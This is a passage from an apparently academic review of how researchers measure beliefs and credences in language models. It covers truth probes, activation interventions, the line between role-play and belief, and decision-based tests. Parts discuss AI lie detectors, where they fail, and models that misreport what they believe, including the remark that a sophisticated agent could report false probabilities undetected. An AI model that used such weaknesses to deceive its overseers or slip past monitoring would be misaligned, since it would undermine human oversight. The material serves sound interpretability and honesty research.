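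In a more realistic version, each prompt said whether an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet stated a view on the text that the probes had to classify, but when that text was about a company, almost half of them still gave her wrong answer.

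Characters like Alice are a serious problem for anyone who looks for beliefs by their logical consistency. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what different people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent. More elaborate consistency tests would therefore rule out "Banana" but not Alice. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, but labels don't ensure that a probe detects the model's view rather than a character's. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes and found that many failed when a model played someone with false beliefs.

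### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right about things the model should know. If they are credences, they should also do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This rules out features like "Banana" that have nothing to do with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein include the criterion because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They compare it with interpreting a stranger's language, which we begin by assuming she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy is not enough, though, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate and still failed on negated statements.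 In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing probes on statements nobody could know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A probe that gave 0.98 for such a statement would probably not be reading a credence.

*Coherence* requires the readings to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same number. A probe must also handle combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The criterion rules out probes that respond to surface features such as "not", and researchers can test it without knowing which statements are true. Yet Alice's opinions can be as coherent as the model's. The criterion may also rule out too much, because a perfect probe will give incoherent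 readings if the model's credences are incoherent.

A state meets the criterion of *uniformity* if researchers can decode it in the same way for every subject, from cities to numbers, so a probe that works only for the sizes of numbers isn't enough. The criterion is partly practical, since a method that works across known subjects is more likely to work on a new one. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. In one layer of Llama 2 13B, the directions that separated true from false were almost at right angles for plain and negated statements about cities. They lined up in later layers, however, and some other mismatches disappeared in the larger 70B model. Uniformity isn't enough to identify belief, because a model could represent "most people think so" in the same way for every subject. A model could also track the truth with a different representation for each subject, and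 Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense.

The remaining criterion, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state when it generates text, the way an agent relies on beliefs. It rules out information that a probe can extract but the model doesn't use. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate forecasts that the model itself doesn't use.

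A model's use of an internal state isn't enough to make that state a belief, because models also use many states that aren't beliefs, such as a representation of what the user wants to hear. Use is also hard to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

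### What is true and what the model believes

Training a probe to predict whether statements are true has a flaw that better data can't fully remove, because truth and belief differ wherever the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 statements and wrong about the other ten. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would agree with 90 of the labels. Another probe might combine those beliefs with other clues in the activations and correct five of the errors. Training would favour this second probe because it agrees with 95 labels, although it is a worse measure of what the model believes.

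One solution is to use only statements that the model almost certainly knows, as Marks and Tegmark did. The truth labels then match the model's beliefs on nearly all the training data. But the probe remains untested on statements that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, where a measure of belief would be most useful. Another option is to label each statement with the model's own answer. The probe would then learn to predict what the model says, but it was meant to detect when the model believes something other than what it says.

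Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope to extend the method to false ones later. They considered replacing accuracy with *reasonableness*, the requirement that a model believe what its training data supports. This would allow for false beliefs, but is much harder to test, so they rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows.

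The problem is worse for degrees of belief, because every label is either 0 or 1. In a linear probe, doubling the weights and the constant can turn a reading of 0.73 into 0.88 without changing which statements are above 0.5. Training sets the scale to fit the labels, so a reading of 0.88 means roughly that 88% of statements with similar activations are true. If an overconfident model has a credence of 0.95 in each of a group of statements, only 70% of which are true, and their activations look alike, a probe trained on them will read about 0.70. That reading is more accurate about the statements than the model is, but it understates the model's credence by 25 points.

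### Changing the activations

Researchers can get evidence that doesn't depend on labels alone by changing the suspected belief and seeing what the model does. There is some reason to expect models to use a representation of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained small networks in a toy world where every subject has one correct attribute. Each training text names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, and a coin toss decides whether both attributes are correct or both are random. A wrong first attribute therefore makes the second harder to predict, so computing early on whether the text is true should improve the network's predictions. The trained networks developed the same separation of true from false that larger models show. Strictly, the network estimates whether the *text* is reliable, but it can do so only by comparing the text with the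 facts it has memorised, which is close to what a belief does.

Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model stores its judgement of whether a statement is true. They gave Llama 2 13B the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto", saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into the run with "Chicago". Three groups of activations made "TRUE" more likely when copied. One group was at the city's name and probably represented the city. Another came just before the model's answer and already encoded the word "true". The third was at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, where the model could have stored a judgement about the whole statement.

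They averaged the activations in that group separately for true and false statements, and used the difference between the two averages as a truth direction. Shifting activations along such directions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This method was about as accurate as standard training but found directions with a larger effect on the output. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate even if the model relies more on what one of them measures. In 2023, Li and colleagues also made models more truthful by shifting activations along a truth direction, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

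Many tests of this kind examine only a yes-or-no verdict. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), researchers added a direction while the model judged a false statement, which should change "No" to "Yes", and removed it while the model judged a true one, which should change "Yes" to "No". A direction that encoded only "answer Yes" would pass both tests. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a more demanding test, in which a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper, which a tendency to answer "Yes" wouldn't explain.

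*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated a truth direction shared by many domains from directions specific to one domain. In tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 factual questions, most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, but the shared direction made it less so. The paper suggests that shared directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require domain-specific ones. This result is awkward for the four criteria, because the shared direction best met uniformity but did badly on use.

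*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied cases in which the model Minerva-7B repeated a falsehood instead of giving the true answer. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer in none of 25 cases, but removing the direction for the false word restored it in 11. The paper concludes that the probe read a genuine representation that did not control whether the model repeated the falsehood.

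That conclusion is fair, but the model may still use the representation. Removing a person's knowledge that a claim is false wouldn't make her say what is true, so a real belief could fail this test too. The successful intervention isn't evidence of a belief either, because suppressing a false word makes other words more likely. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap between activations and answers, in which models can encode which of two events causes the other but fail to express it when asked yes-or-no questions. The probe's reading and the answer came from the same run of the model, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

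Trying an intervention at every layer can also mislead researchers, because it may work at one of them by luck. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) guarded against this by reporting the median effect across the five layers where the probe performed best, for each of 48 combinations of probe, model and dataset.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) comes closer to testing credences. A *belief state* here is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the process that generates a sequence. The researchers changed a model's activations to match a chosen belief state, then checked whether its predictions changed as that state implies. Because a belief state partly determines the next token, an intervention might change the prediction directly without going through a belief. To separate the two, the researchers also changed the belief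 state in ways that leave the next-token prediction the same. This is possible when, for example, two hidden states make the same next token likely but different tokens after it. These changes still had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations, which suggests that the model was using more than a prediction of the next token.

### Do probes escape the sceptical argument?

Probes avoid several of Keeling and Street's objections. A probe's reading doesn't depend on which reply the program draws, on the temperature, on whether "probably" counts as a yes, or on whether the model describes itself accurately. For simple statements about familiar facts, the interventions are fairly good evidence that some models compute whether a statement is true and use the result. This weakens but doesn't remove Keeling and Street's doubt that the information probes find amounts to a belief.

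A version of the sceptical argument also applies to credences read from activations. Like token probabilities, activations need a bridge principle to connect them with a credence. A labelled probe gets this principle from its training labels, which describe the world rather than the model. The method of Burns and colleagues gets it from a loss that pushes every reading towards 0 or 1. Neither gives any reason to think that a reading of 0.7 corresponds to a credence of 0.7.

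Interventions could provide that reason. If a state is a credence, weakening it slightly should make the model slightly more willing to check a claim or give it up. The work on belief states is promising because the correct probabilities are known in advance, but there is no known correct probability for a model's opinion about who directed a film. Existing probes also do worst when a model says something it doesn't believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that activation probes performed much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. A probe could still be reading a real credence in some of these experiments, at least well enough to rank statements correctly. But to measure credences, it would have to output 0.95 when a model is 95% sure of a false statement, and training on labels of what is actually true teaches it to output a lower number.

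## Beliefs that shift with the prompt, the role and the reasoning

Even a perfect probe could mislead researchers, because the text they give a model may change the belief they want to measure. Ramsey worried that offering a person a bet might change their belief in the same way. The worry is greater with a language model, since one sentence at the start of a conversation can change much of the model's later output.

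### When a prompt changes the belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe how this problem affects research on lying. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies. They often get them by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, treating the answer as its belief, and then putting the model in a situation that encourages a different answer. If the model contradicts its first answer, they label the second one a lie. This assumes that the model still believes its first answer, and Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it sometimes doesn't.

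In one case study, they gave Google's Gemini a *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. This looked like a good way to produce lies, because Gemini could give a false answer about its identity without working anything out first, and nothing in the prompt revealed the true answer.

The researchers then tried to get Gemini to leave its role by writing "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This almost always worked when the system prompt had given Gemini an obviously fictional role, and it also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". But after "You are Qwen", Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safety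 training. Smith and colleagues conclude that the system prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answers were honest.

The plausibility of the prompt seems to matter. All four models that the researchers asked rated the Qwen prompts as far more realistic than the fictional ones. In less formal tests, telling Gemini that it was a political figure or a fictional character did not have the same lasting effect.

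Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt. They rejected this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction, and Gemini dropped that role easily. Their argument isn't decisive, because a request to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but doesn't clearly cancel "You are Qwen", which doesn't mention pretending. Companies often give a chatbot their own brand name, and a model might keep such an identity because it infers that the developer wants it to. One of the four prompt templates even included instructions for answering users' questions about the model's background.

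Whether a measurement is right depends on whether the model believes what the prompt says or merely obeys it. Suppose a probe puts Gemini's credence that Google made it at 0.95 without the system prompt and 0.10 with it. If the prompt changed the belief, both readings may be accurate, and a researcher who labels Gemini's answer under the prompt a lie will count a correct reading as an error. If Gemini still believes that Google made it, the reading of 0.10 is badly wrong.

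### Pretence and belief in a role

Fictional roles can also make it hard to tell what a model believes. In a prompt from MASK, a collection of tests for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK's scoring procedure would count the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the situation. When they asked it who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, although being asked may have made it suspect this.

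In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) point out that role-play is inherently hard to tell from the real thing, and that theories of role-play often make unclear predictions. In their example, a chatbot is told to sell cars for more than they are worth, while its weights encode the true values. On what they call the *simulator view*, only the salesman character has beliefs and intentions, and there is no actor behind it with opinions of its own. On the *persona selection view*, training teaches a model to simulate many characters and then to favour a helpful assistant. This view leaves open whether the model is like an actor who could drop the role. If there is no actor, a method can't find the model's real opinion behind the role, because there isn't one.

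*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* looked for such an opinion with truth probes. The researchers mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B in 15 roles and repeated some of the tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Ten of the roles were historical figures, such as Darwin, and five were general types from past eras. For each role, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

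The researchers induced the roles in several ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the character. Another was extra training on 300 answers written in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, used training on a description of the character's outlook and on passages in which the character reflects on itself. For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice. This can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

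They rescaled the probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested behaviour by starting the model off with a false claim and then writing, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used a separate question to test whether the model would reason from the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Extra training | Rise in probe reading | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
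|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row can be compared only roughly with the other two because it uses different statements. Its probe figure is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, and its other figures cover 390 falsehoods on 13 subjects.

Models trained on answers in character played the role convincingly, giving the character's identity 98% of the time. When challenged, though, they usually withdrew the character's false beliefs, often without leaving the role. They defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so they weren't just giving way to any challenge. Together, these results are good evidence that the models were pretending. System prompts also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings.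 Open Character Training went further, making Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often.

The paper acknowledges that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. After Llama was trained on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43. Training had raised it by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before the model took on any role. Llama might have been unsure whether these statements were false, but they also sound more plausible than most falsehoods, and a probe that responds to plausibility would rate them higher. We therefore can't take 0.38 as the model's credence in them.

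Changes in the probe's readings are better evidence than their levels, but a role can also make a statement more likely to occur. A claim about the aether is less surprising from a Victorian scientist than from a modern chatbot. If the probe responds to how likely a statement is, it will exaggerate any change in belief. This possibility makes the tiny rise from ordinary role-play stronger evidence of pretence, and the larger rise from Open Character Training weaker evidence of belief. The behavioural test gives the readings some independent support, since the models defended about 7% of statements with a probe reading one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

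### Recovering a default belief

von Klinski and colleagues avoided the question of what a character believes by choosing a reference point. They defined a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. They then counted as a lie any answer that contradicted the default belief, even if it agreed with the character the model was playing. Their reason was practical, since a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

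Researchers tested three models with up to 70 billion parameters in 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each role had about 100 yes-or-no questions that the character would get wrong. Every model answered each question once as an assistant and once in the role, giving 8,916 responses in total.

Most existing lie detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on these responses from Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt that gave the model a role, and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role prompt. In this version, the flat-earther says the earth is flat in one copy of the conversation and round in another.

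They also tested whether probes respond to obedience. In one example, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the rule, while a wrong answer appears in square brackets. The table compares three earlier probes with a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Right answer breaks a rule |
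|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With the same role prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe ranked a falsehood above a truth in about two thirds of comparisons. The probe seems to respond more to whether the model follows instructions than to what the character believes, and a model told to play a flat-earther is not following instructions when it says that the earth is round. When a prompt said that a character privately held a false belief, without asking her to express it, the same probe still separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly (0.993). A probe's reading can therefore change in a role without any change in the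 assistant's or the character's beliefs.

The new probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models, both with separate prompts and with the same role prompt. This is strong evidence that a model's activations still distinguish true answers from false ones while it plays a character who would deny the truth. It is weaker evidence about default belief, because the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, and only on those questions would a probe for the assistant's opinion give different results from a probe for truth.

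### Whose belief is it?

A default belief is by definition the assistant's, but the assistant is only one candidate for the thing that has beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if attributing the belief makes sense of its behaviour, whether or not it has a real mind. Chalmers assigns these states to virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

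Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his reasons. The model is an abstract function, fixed by its design and weights. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process successive parts of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and each chip handles many conversations at once.

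A conversation can also switch from one model to another. On Chalmers's view, the same subject continues as long as the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance* view, which identifies the subject with one model's part in one conversation. On that view, switching models brings in a new subject.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing in a language model lasts long enough to hold a belief through a conversation, because little connects one step of the computation to the next except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores numbers as it processes each token, and later steps retrieve them. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it has 64,000 separate connections to the 100 earlier positions. Each connection carries 128 numbers. This makes it more plausible that a state formed early in a conversation can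 affect what comes later. However, a computer with the same weights could recompute these numbers from the transcript, so the reply shows that the steps are more richly connected, but not that the model has a memory independent of the text.

Beckmann and Butlin add two views in which personas help identify the subject, one at the level of the conversation and one at the level of the model. They were partly responding to work on emergent misalignment, where one persona recurs in many conversations. They also accept that there may be no single clearly correct answer.

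Researchers need to say whether the credence they want to measure belongs to the weights, a single conversation or a persona, though they can do this without settling the metaphysics. To measure a credence that belongs to the weights, they should vary the conversations widely and look for what stays the same. For one that belongs to a single conversation, they should keep the earlier text fixed and vary only the final question. A persona's credence should reappear whenever that persona does.

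The choice also affects the Qwen experiment. "Alibaba made me" is false if "me" refers to the network that Google trained, but it may be true of the character Qwen. The model could then make the claim sincerely without holding a false belief. Questions about the shape of the earth are a clearer test, because the answer doesn't depend on who is speaking.

### When reasoning changes the answer

A model's answers can differ even when the prompt and the role stay the same, because the reasoning it writes before answering varies from run to run. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 three kinds of problem: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

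For each of 30 cases of each kind of problem, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a numerical probability. They then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability each time, which gave 25 probabilities per case and 750 per model for each kind of problem.

The *intraclass correlation* shows how much of the variation comes from the reasoning. If *B* is the variance between different pieces of reasoning and *W* is the variance between answers that follow the same piece, then

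intraclass correlation = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

The measure is 0 if the choice of reasoning makes no difference and 1 if that choice fully determines the answer. Smolin and Wilder typically found values around 0.5, so about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which reasoning the model happened to write.

This affects how researchers should average. Suppose *B* and *W* are both 100, so each source has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 25 answers that follow one piece of reasoning still has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100/25) ≈ 10.2 points. If each of the 25 answers follows its own piece of reasoning, the standard deviation is √(200/25) ≈ 2.8 points. The second average is more stable, but it may describe an opinion that was not present in any single run.

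A correlation of 0.5 is a share of the variation, and the total variation might be small, so the model's opinions aren't necessarily very unstable. If all 25 probabilities for a patient fell between 0.10 and 0.14, the reasoning could account for half of the variation without making any practical difference.

### One stable belief or many short-lived ones?

Suppose a model reasons about the same patient in two separate runs, and puts the chance of kidney disease at 20% in one and 40% in the other. It might have a stable credence of 30%, with the reasoning distorting its report each time. Or it might have reached a credence of 20% in one run and 40% in the other, and reported both correctly. The stated probabilities alone can't distinguish these two cases.

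One way to tell short-lived beliefs from distortions of the stated number is to check whether the difference between runs also appears in the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested this with 20 new pieces of reasoning per case. They put the same piece before each of 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about what to do, and used a statistical model to predict one set of answers from the other. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets followed the same reasoning. This favours short-lived beliefs, since a distortion of the stated number alone would not help predict decisions. However, predictions still had some success when the two sets followed different reasoning about the same case, so the runs also had something in common.

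The reasoning was still in the model's context when it answered, so the stated probability and the vote could instead both repeat a verdict in that text, such as that a player is probably innocent. Researchers could remove the verdict and keep the arguments, or tell the model that a fact in one of the arguments is wrong. A belief based on that fact should then weaken, in the model's decisions as well as its stated probability. Irrelevant text of the same length should have much less effect.

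The natural way to test a role is to end it without giving the model new evidence about the subject. Someone pretending that the earth is flat can stop at once, but someone who believes it needs a reason to change her mind. By this test, Gemini's fictional roles look like pretence and its identity as Qwen looks more like belief. To rule out that Gemini is just obeying an instruction about how to introduce itself, researchers could give it a task in which its identity matters but nobody asks about it, such as choosing between Google's manual and Alibaba's to correct a fault in its own settings. If it chose Alibaba's, such an instruction would be a poor explanation.

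While a model is playing a role, researchers could also change the internal state that von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads. If that state is a belief the model keeps while pretending, weakening it should make the model slower to abandon the character's claims when challenged. If weakening it has no effect, the model may not be using the state.

The answer probably differs from one proposition to another. Llama learned about the aether in training, and ordinary role-play hardly changed its probe readings on such subjects. But a model has no settled opinion about a patient it has never encountered, so it must form one on the spot, and two runs can reasonably produce different opinions. Smith and colleagues propose that researchers look for one belief that stays the same across contexts and one that changes easily. Such a pair would also help test measurement methods. If a method found the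 two beliefs equally unstable, at least some of the instability would have to come from the method.

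## Inferring beliefs from decisions

A belief should affect what its holder does. If a model is 90% sure that a patient is healthy, it should be less likely to recommend treatment than if it is 40% sure, whatever confidence it reports. Researchers can therefore use decisions to check the other methods. Keeling and Street did not assess this approach in 2024. It has since produced the strongest reply to their scepticism, although some of its early results seemed to support their scepticism.

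### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models bet on what they appear to believe. They took questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and measured each model's confidence that each event would happen, both by asking the model and by reading its token probabilities. Then they offered the model a bet at odds based on the site's forecast. In one version they told it to maximise its expected winnings, and in another to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which rewards caution.

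If the market gives an event a 40% chance, a model that gives it 55% should bet that it will happen, and a model that gives it 30% should bet that it won't. No model chose the side that fitted its measured confidence more than 79% of the time in any version of the test. The GPT models often chose the other side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could turn a given probability into a bet.

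A model that bet on an event under one goal usually also bet on it under the other, with agreement of about 85% to 90%, so the bets were not random. The models may have had stable opinions about these events that neither asking them nor reading their token probabilities measured. But a fixed habit, such as always betting against the less likely outcome, would also produce this agreement.

The prompt may have added to the mismatch. It described the market as fair, with no risk-free profit, and instructed the models to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that took "fair" to mean the market's probability was correct would have had no reason to prefer either side. Ramsey's worry about bets applies here too. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no preference would match its earlier confidence about half the time, not less.

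GPT-4o did much better when the decision was whether to stand by an answer. Pal and colleagues told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. They scored the results from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model was consistently more likely to keep answers it had more confidence in. With confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average across four collections of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.04 with token probabilities but 0.59 with answer frequencies. How well measured confidence matches a model's decisions can therefore depend heavily on both the kind of decision and the measure used.

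When a model's bet contradicts its measured confidence, the method may have measured its belief incorrectly, or the model may have had a goal other than winning the bet. Researchers can't tell which without knowing the model's goals.

### Two tests that don't assume what a model wants

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offered a way around this problem. It showed that a model's reported beliefs have testable consequences even if researchers know nothing about its preferences, as long as the model has preferences and acts on them fairly consistently.

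The main condition is *sufficiency*, which requires a reported belief to contain all the information about the outcome that the model's decisions reveal. Suppose three models each examine 200 patients and report a 30% chance of illness for each patient. Each model then diagnoses 100 as ill and the rest as healthy. The table shows how many patients in each group turn out to be ill.

| Model | Ill, out of 100 diagnosed as ill | Ill, out of 100 diagnosed as healthy |
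|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

Model A's reports pass the test because, once we know that it reported 30%, its diagnosis doesn't help us predict who is ill. Model B's reports fail because the patients it diagnosed as ill were five times as likely to be ill as the others. It must have used information that separated the two groups, yet it reported the same number for both. In both cases 60 of the 200 patients are ill, so Models A and B are equally well calibrated and a calibration test would not distinguish them. Model C is badly calibrated but passes, because its reports may honestly express a mistaken belief.

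In symbols, if *p* is the reported probability, *a* the action and θ the true outcome, sufficiency requires

Pr(*a* | *p*, θ) = Pr(*a* | *p*).

This condition follows if the reported probability is the model's real credence and the model chooses, perhaps with some randomness, according to that credence and its preferences. If the model has the same credence for two patients, it is then equally likely to give them a particular diagnosis, even if one is ill and the other is healthy. Among patients with the same reported probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should therefore be ill no more often than the rest, apart from chance.

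The argument covers many kinds of agent, including those that make random errors, stay close to a default habit or weigh losses more heavily than gains. It requires the agent's preferences to depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, anyone could explain any behaviour by saying that the model likes to do whatever it does in each case. But the restriction can make an accurate report fail. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily than younger ones at the same credence, just because of their age. If older patients are also ill more often than the model believes, its diagnoses will carry information that its honest reports lack. Yamin and colleagues chose to count such a tendency as part of the model's belief, because nobody could use behaviour to tell the two apart.

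A model that reported random numbers and chose actions at random would also satisfy sufficiency. The team therefore added a second condition, *monotonicity*, which requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the reported belief rises. This is simple with two actions, since a model that diagnoses illness more often at 40% than at 20% should diagnose it even more often at 60%. But the tests also let the model defer, and deferrals can reasonably rise and then fall as the probability of illness increases.

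To handle three actions, the researchers give each one a value *d* for how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health. When a model reports a 20% probability of illness, it might choose these actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, for an average *d* of 0.25. When it reports 60%, it might choose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, for an average of 0.70. Monotonicity requires that this average never fall as the reported probability rises.

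The real values of *d* are unknown, so the researchers search for values that would make the average rise throughout. This makes the test lenient. Even a model that diagnosed illness *less* often as its reported probability rose would pass, because the researchers would find that it acts as if it preferred wrong diagnoses.

### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four tasks. Two used real records on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying babies, used probabilities that a pediatrics expert had built into a network of symptoms and causes. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other.

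Sufficiency failed a statistical test in all 16 pairings of model and task. To see how much information the reports left out, the researchers used the reported probability alone to predict who was ill, then added the model's action and measured how much the squared error fell. For model B in the invented example, the error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, a 19% reduction. The table shows the real reductions, rounded to the nearest percent. A negative figure means adding the action made the predictions slightly worse.

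| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The gaps were small on average for the three stronger configurations, and the improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings. But the gaps differed greatly between tasks. On heart disease, every model's decisions contained a good deal of information that its reports left out, and DeepSeek's gap was larger than model B's. Validating DeepSeek's reports on fever would therefore not have justified trusting them equally on heart disease.

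The evidence for monotonicity was stronger. Choices moved clearly in a consistent direction in nine pairings and were compatible with a weaker version of the condition in six. The only clear violation, by Llama on fever, was slight.

The stronger models also gave steady reports when the researchers told them they would be scored by squared error, a rule that favours honest reports. Their numbers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed by 0.22, more than twice its normal variation of 0.10.

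A model's reports can fail sufficiency even if it hides nothing. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in some cases and 0.4 in others, but rounds both to 0.3 when asked. If it diagnoses illness only when its credence is 0.4, its decisions will contain information that the rounding removed. Random variation in the reports has the same effect, and repeated reports about the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the model forms a new, short-lived opinion in each conversation, its decision in one could add information even to a perfectly accurate report of its opinion in another. Averaging many reports per patient would show how much of the gap comes from such variation.

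A model could also pass both tests while reporting probabilities far from its actual credences. For example, a model that always reported half its credence, giving 0.4 when its credence was 0.8, would pass. Its actions would add no information about its credence, since anyone who knew the rule could calculate the credence exactly from the report, and its choices would still rise and fall with its reports. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to a failure to disprove the report than to proof that the model holds the belief. They add that the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent, which could report a false probability and then choose as if it believed it.

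### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin's team tested one report against one decision. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder, who had also worked on the earlier paper, inferred a belief from many responses at once. They used the problems about kidney disease, the game of Werewolf and social science experiments. Their main study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases of each kind.

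Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how probable the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the remaining 12 stated the conditions for acting in three different ways:

- a minimum probability, such as "at least 20%";
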